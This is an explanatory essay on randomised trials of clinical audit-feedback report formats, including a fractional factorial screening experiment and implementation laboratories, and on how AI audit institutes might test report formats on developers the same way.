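Testing changes one at a time is slow when there are many ways to write a report. Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues (2022) tested six changes at once in *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*. They invited people who receive reports from five British clinical audits, on subjects such as diabetes and heart attacks, to read a page online from an audit report with realistic but invented results.

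Each of the six changes could be on or off:

- a comparison with the top 25% instead of the average
- a graph as well as text
- specific recommendations
- links that opened to show more detail
- a photograph of a fictional patient, with a quotation
- less distracting text

Six on-or-off changes can produce 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 versions of the page. Preparing and checking all of them for five audits would have taken more work, so the researchers used half, which makes this a "fractional" factorial design. They coded each change as +1 when it was on and −1 when it was off, and used only the versions in which:

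*F* = *A* × *B* × *C* × *D* × *E*

This rule keeps the 32 versions with an even number of changes switched on. Each change is on in 16 of them and off in the other 16, and each of the other five changes is on in half of each set. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of the graph by comparing everyone who saw one with everyone who didn't, and use the same people to estimate the effect of the recommendations. The researchers needed about 500 participants, rather than the 3,000 that six separate trials of that size would have needed.

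Using only half the versions makes some effects impossible to separate. For example, the effect of the sixth change can't be distinguished from any extra effect that appears only when the other five combine in a particular way. The researchers assumed that such complicated effects were negligible, which is usually reasonable. They could still estimate how each pair of changes worked together.

#### What the experiment found

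The experiment offered participants a £25 voucher and randomised 1,241 entries, but over five days someone connected to a single general practice completed it repeatedly. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't identify the duplicates. They discarded all 603 entries from those days, which left 638.

The main outcome was how strongly people intended to meet the audit's standard over the next three months, on a scale from −3 to +3. None of the six changes clearly raised intention on its own. Intention varied more with which audit people belonged to and whether they treated patients. In the diabetes audit, managers and administrators scored almost 0.9 points lower than clinicians, perhaps because they had less control over treatment.

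Some changes seemed to interfere with each other. Intention was about 0.2 points higher when the page had either a graph or the links to more detail than when it had both or neither. The researchers' model predicted a score of 2.40 for clinicians who saw the best combination and 1.22 for the worst. But only about 20 people saw each version, and picking the extremes from so many predictions tends to exaggerate the difference. The researchers also did not correct for testing many effects, because they wanted promising ideas for later trials and accepted that some would be false alarms.

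The results on comprehension are more useful to someone writing an AI audit. Removing distracting text made the page slightly easier to understand. Comparing results with the top 25% made the page slightly harder to understand, unless it also had links to an explanation. An evaluator who uses a demanding benchmark should therefore explain it briefly.

#### Why intention is a weak outcome

Telling a researcher that you intend to improve takes little effort, and clinicians in the diabetes audit already averaged about 1.8 out of 3, which left limited room for a better report to raise the score. People typically looked at the page for just over a minute. The results weren't their own, so they had no reason to feel defensive, and they didn't have to find the time or money to change anything afterwards.

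The transfusion trials show how much this matters, because they tested similar ideas in real hospitals and found no benefit. In the surgical trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the redesigned reports ran from a 7-percentage-point loss to a 4-point gain, so a large benefit was unlikely.

An AI evaluator could run a similar online experiment with several hundred engineers from many companies, so the small number of frontier developers would not limit the sample. Measuring what the engineers do would be better than measuring what they intend to do. Each engineer could get one version of the Welsh report, a small copy of the faulty filter and an hour to repair it. The evaluator would then test each repair on requests the engineer had not seen. This would show which version helps engineers find and fix the fault, but not whether a real manager would give them time to do so.

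### Audit programmes that test themselves

A trial that compares two good audit reports needs a large sample, and researchers often can't recruit enough hospitals for a single project. *Reinvigorating stagnant science* (Grimshaw, Ivers and colleagues, 2019) proposes running these trials inside audit programmes that already send out reports. It calls such a partnership between a programme and researchers an "implementation laboratory".

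The programme randomly sends its usual report to some recipients and a new version, B, to the others. If B works better, the programme adopts it and tests it against version C. If C is no better, the programme drops it and tries D. These tests cost relatively little because the programme already collects the results and would have sent a report anyway. Even small gains can be worthwhile, since changing the comparator in a report costs almost nothing and may affect thousands of recipients.

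A Scottish trial randomised all 795 dental practices in a programme to receive different kinds of feedback on their antibiotic prescribing, or none. According to Grimshaw and colleagues, feedback reduced prescribing by 6%, and adding advice on what to do and a comparison with the region reduced it further. Sending the feedback three times in a year worked no better than sending it twice, so the programme could drop the third report.

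There is little evidence yet that these laboratories keep improving their audits over time. The transfusion trials came from one of them and found nothing worth adopting. *Embedded trials within national clinical audit programmes* (Alderson, Willis and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 31 people, including audit staff, clinicians and researchers. It notes that no laboratory had yet tested different interventions one after another. *Using Social Network Analysis to Inform Implementation Science Infrastructure Development* describes the literature as "still nascent", with little guidance for teams that want to build a laboratory.

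The interviews suggest that progress is slow because many audit teams had little money or spare time, and some feared that a disappointing trial result would threaten their funding. An AI evaluator might have the same fear, because a company could ask why it was paying for a 90-page report that worked no better than a two-page one. But one researcher suggested that not running trials might be unethical, since audit programmes change their reports anyway without finding out whether the changes help.

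#### What an AI institute or regulator would need

A government institute that tests models from several developers could start a laboratory, as could a regulator that receives many audit reports, or perhaps an industry body. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body would see findings from several companies, but its members might not want to publish evidence that they ignore most of those findings.

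Before testing starts, the companies need to agree to receive findings in different formats. They also need to give whoever runs the laboratory the right to retest every finding after a fixed period and record the result, even if the details stay private. Without that right, the trial would measure whether companies announce repairs instead of whether they make them. Someone outside the institute should analyse the results according to a plan published in advance, and the institute should publish them even if the new format fails.

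Grimshaw and colleagues recommend that both partners commit for at least three years. The calculations above suggest that three years may be too short for AI audits unless several institutes pool their findings. They could do this under a "master protocol", a single plan for testing several ideas. *What is the role of randomised trials in implementation science?* recommends borrowing this approach from cancer research. To combine their results, the institutes would have to agree on what counts as a serious finding and a verified fix.

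Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 software flaws to about 680 open-source projects by November 2026. It could start testing report formats by randomly assigning each new project to receive either its current reports or a version with a suggested patch and a test that confirms the repair. A similar number of projects and reports would be enough to detect a gain of 6.2 points, even with a correlation of 0.2 between flaws in the same project, as long as a few projects didn't account for most of the flaws. Many of the recipients would be volunteers, whose motives differ from an AI company's, so an institute would still have to test the better format on AI developers.
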